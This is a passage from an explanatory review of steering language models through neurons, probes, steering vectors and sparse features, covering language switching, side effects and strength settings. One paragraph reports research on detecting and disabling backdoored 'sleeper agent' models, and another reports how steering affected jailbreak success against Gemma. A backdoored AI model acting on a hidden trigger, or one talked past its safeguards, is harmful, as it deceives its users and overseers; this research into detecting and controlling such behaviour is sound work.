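However, the project could not narrow this down to one neuron. Neuron 4288 in layer 20 looked like the hallucination neuron because its weight in the classifier was 1.65 times the next largest, but it failed all six independent checks. It had stood out mostly because the classifier was trained with an L1 penalty on the total size of its weights. When several neurons carry much the same information, this penalty tends to make the classifier keep one and drop the rest. With a weaker penalty, 219 neurons had positive weights and accuracy rose to 80.5%.

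The gap was wider for inference-time intervention, a method that uses probes to find attention heads whose activations distinguish true statements from false ones, and then pushes those heads in the "true" direction. On 500 trivia questions, it lowered the model's accuracy by 5.8 percentage points. Forty-three answers went from right to wrong, and 30 of these named the wrong person or thing, so the model had not simply become more cautious. (A net loss of 29 answers implies that about 14 went from wrong to right.)

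*Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, reports a similar result for backdoors. Anthropic had earlier described a simple probe that could catch "sleeper agents", models with a hidden behaviour of this kind. Harabor and colleagues tested whether a direction for detecting the backdoor could also switch it off. They pushed 16 backdoored models along a direction built from the same six questions, and it worked no better than random directions. A direction built from the input that triggers the backdoor worked better, but someone who has just downloaded a suspicious model doesn't know that input.

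Some features steer a model's answer while others that seem to mean the same thing don't. A 2026 post on the Transformer Circuits Thread collected ten groups of three to five features with similar-looking descriptions, where only one feature in each group changed the model's answer when researchers pushed it down. For the question "What is the color of a sapphire?", three features looked related to blue, judging by the tokens they promoted, but closer inspection showed that one wasn't specific to blue. Picking a feature from each group by its description might work little better than guessing, which would succeed between a fifth and a third of the time.

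Whether steering worked has to be judged by the model's replies, because a probe's reading can change when the replies don't. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) tests separately whether changing neurons linked to personality traits shifts a probe's reading and whether it shifts what the model writes. The first is much easier to achieve. If a researcher raises the activations of "extraversion" neurons and a probe in a later layer reads the stream that contains their output, the probe's extraversion score will probably rise even if the model's replies stay exactly the same.

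A direction can fail to steer because it is a by-product that no later layer uses, or because self-repair makes up for the change. It can also control only some uses of a concept, as Claude's direction for "Spanish" did.

### Sets of neurons

Predictions usually depend on many neurons, so an obvious improvement is to adjust many at once. Researchers have most often tried this to switch the language a model writes in, because a program can easily check whether the switch worked.

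In *Language Arithmetics*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons that are active mostly in one or two of 21 languages. For each neuron, they measured how often it was active in each language, scaled these frequencies to sum to one, and calculated their entropy. Low entropy means that a few languages account for most of the neuron's activity. In Llama-3.1-8B, most of the neurons they found are in the second half of the layers.

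They then asked the model six simple questions, such as "Where are you from?", in each language and tried to make it answer in another one, without mentioning that language in the prompt. They compared three ways of changing the neurons. The table shows how often the answer came out in the target language at their strongest setting, which used the top 5% of neurons:

| Change to the neurons | Target language switched on | Source language also switched off |
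|---|---|---|
| Add the neuron's average activation in the target language | 43.3% | 55.4% |
| Replace the activation with a fixed value | 32.8% | 42.8% |
| Add a difference between average activations | 37.5% | 51.2% |

Adding to the activations worked better than replacing them, perhaps because it preserves more of the original context. Switching off the language of the question also helped, but the best method still failed almost half the time.

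This is lower than the result for the single neuron that made Qwen3-4B answer all 12 test questions in Chinese, but nobody ran both methods on the same model and languages, so the results don't show whether single neurons or sets work better in general. The 55.4% is an average over 21 languages, some of them rare in the training data, and languages such as Chinese, Korean and German were easier to force than the rest. Gurgurov and colleagues also used a model without instruction training.

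Related languages share neurons, which limits how precise such a control can be. In Llama-3.1-8B, Swedish and Danish share 290 language neurons, about three quarters of each language's total. Switching off the Danish neurons would therefore affect Swedish too.

Chinese is an extreme case. By the overlap method described earlier, 93% of the neurons associated with Chinese in Llama-3.1-8B are also associated with at least one other language, usually Japanese. Ablating the few neurons specific to Chinese raised the model's loss on Chinese by only 0.01. Ablating 232 neurons that Chinese shares with Japanese raised the loss by 1.24 on Chinese and 0.92 on Japanese.

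This makes a more striking result harder to interpret. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) ablated the neurons most selective for Chinese in the same model. The average loss per token rose by 10.7 on a Chinese sentence, which means each correct token typically became about 44,000 times less likely. The loss on an English sentence rose by 0.5, which the paper describes as almost unchanged.

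The contrast is real, but a rise of 0.5 still means that the typical probability of the correct English token fell by 39%. The comparison also covers only English, which shares few neurons with Chinese. Predictions for Japanese text might have become much worse. A control that is supposed to affect only one thing needs tests on the things most similar to it, and English is too different from Chinese to be a hard test.

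Even when suppression works, it can have an unintended result. Gurgurov and colleagues switched off the neurons for widely used languages one after another, and each time the model used the next most probable language instead. Similarly, the assistant that was kept from saying "Could you" could still ask a question starting with "Which". In either case, the operator may not want the replacement.

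For behaviours less clear-cut than languages, the same neurons can contribute both to a behaviour a developer wants to reduce and to one the developer wants to keep. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* found that the key neurons for safety and helpfulness overlap significantly, but that the two require different patterns of activation in those neurons. Activating the shared neurons in the pattern for helpfulness made the model less safe, and activating them in the pattern for safety made it less helpful. Reasoning depended on different neurons.

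One way around this is to leave the shared neurons alone. *DPN-LE* (2026) subtracts each neuron's average activation on texts low in a personality trait from its average on texts high in it. It then changes only the neurons that are exclusive to one side, about 0.5% of the total. This should reduce side effects, but it can only help if enough of the behaviour depends on exclusive neurons, which evidently isn't the case for Chinese in Llama.

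### Steering vectors, features and sparse models

A steering vector doesn't have to line up with individual neurons. The simplest kind is the difference between two average activations in the residual stream, like the one that made Qwen3-8B call tools. More elaborate ones are trained by adjusting the vector until the model's outputs match a set of examples.

Shone and Dunlap found that neurons' output vectors steered models about as well as trained methods did. Neurons worked better for steering than as detectors, which fits the view of a neuron as a vector that training has already shaped to influence later layers. If a suitable neuron exists, nobody has to collect examples of the behaviour. But the search for a JSON neuron in Llama found none that worked reliably, whereas developers can try to train a vector for any behaviour they have examples of.

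An even simpler alternative is to write an instruction in the prompt. Prompting generally steers models more effectively than sparse autoencoder features do, and so do several simple trained baselines. The comparison with prompting is slightly unfair, since developers train chat models to follow instructions. But in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (2026), adding a difference of averages changed a model's personality more successfully than personality prompts did in 11 of 14 models. An instruction also does little if the model ignores it or a user talks the model out of following it.

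Sparse autoencoder features therefore compete with probes on raw activations as detectors, and with methods that need much less compute as actuators. Their best use may be finding out what a model represents before anyone has a particular behaviour in mind, since people can only design a probe or steering vector for something they have already thought of.

OpenAI has tried changing the model instead of the tool. It trained small transformers in which nearly all the weights are zero, so each neuron is connected to only a few others. In these models, the circuits for simple tasks are smaller and easier to follow than in ordinary ones. A neuron with few connections would be a good candidate for a control, because an engineer could trace most of the effects of changing its activation. But such models are inefficient to train to a given level of ability, and the approach doesn't yet help control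 existing large models.

### One vector, four tasks

All these actuators have a strength setting. Hewitt tested two natural assumptions about using them. The first is that a feature's intensity corresponds to the length of its vector, so turning up the strength gives more of the same effect. The second is that adding two vectors combines their features, so two controls can run at once.

The vector mentioned earlier, with its four tasks at four strengths, contradicts the first assumption, because at each strength it steered towards one task alone. (One of the tasks was to write with negative sentiment.)

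A small example shows how this is possible. Let a push of strength t along some direction reach two later ReLU neurons, P and Q. P's activation is ReLU(t − 1) and Q's is ReLU(t − 2). P raises the logits of words that suit task A. Q lowers those logits twice as strongly and raises the logits of words that suit task B:

| Strength t | Activation of P | Activation of Q | Effect on task A (P − 2Q) | Effect on task B (Q) |
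|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | −1 | 2 |

At a strength of 2, the push promotes only task A, at 3 it promotes only task B, and at 4 it works against task A. Someone who tested the vector at 2 and then turned it up for a stronger effect would get a different behaviour.

In a second experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors, each of which steered the model towards a different task. Adding both steered it towards a third, unrelated task. Again, a later neuron with a threshold could produce this. If each vector raises the neuron's input by 1 and the neuron becomes active only above 1.5, it takes both vectors to activate it. An operator with ten controls would have 45 pairs to test, or 1,013 combinations if larger groups are included.

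One objection is that Hewitt's vectors are artificial, and that vectors taken from a model's ordinary activity might be much better behaved. Hewitt replies that nobody has clearly defined a natural vector. An average of activations may resemble nothing the model ever computes, and vectors trained by gradient descent tend to steer better than differences of averages.

The reply is fair, but the objection still partly holds for single neurons. A neuron's output vector isn't the result of a search for strange behaviour. Training also exposed the later layers to that vector at many different strengths, so they could learn to respond to it sensibly within its usual range. In Qwen and Llama, the pushes that switched languages or turned addition into multiplication kept the same effect over a wide range of strengths. Outside the range that occurs in ordinary text, this argument gives no reason to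 expect a neuron's vector to be safer than any other. Hewitt's practical advice applies in both cases: one should expect a model to respond to an intervention in complicated ways, and test the exact strength and combination one plans to use.

### Side effects

Those tests also have to cover side effects, which can be hard to guess. In *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) steered models towards various emotions and personalities, then tested their safety and truthfulness. Anger made the models more toxic but also less likely to leak private information. Joy made them easier to mislead with false claims, worse at protecting privacy and more biased in their preferences. Someone making a customer-service bot more cheerful would probably not think to check whether it had become more likely to leak private information.

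The form of the test also matters, because multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to written answers, as Harabor and colleagues found. A multiple-choice answer takes a single token, and the correct letter only has to score higher than a few others. Steering can cause an error at any of the hundreds of tokens in a written answer.

Reply length can also skew results in the other direction. *Detection Is Not Enough* at first found that steering made Gemma more vulnerable to jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards. That result came from replies cut off after 256 tokens, and it did not hold up when replies could run to 5,000. The grading method mattered too. On the same replies, jailbreak success rose by 2.3 percentage points per unit of steering strength under one version of the method, but by only 0.46 under a later version.

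A trigger that fires rarely can greatly reduce the harm from an imperfect actuator. Inference-time intervention lowered Gemma's trivia accuracy by 5.8 percentage points when it was always on. If a trigger applied it to only 5% of questions, and those questions were no more sensitive to it than the rest, the average loss would be 0.29 points. Even if nearly all its alarms were false, the trigger would prevent most of the loss because it would leave the other 95% of questions alone.
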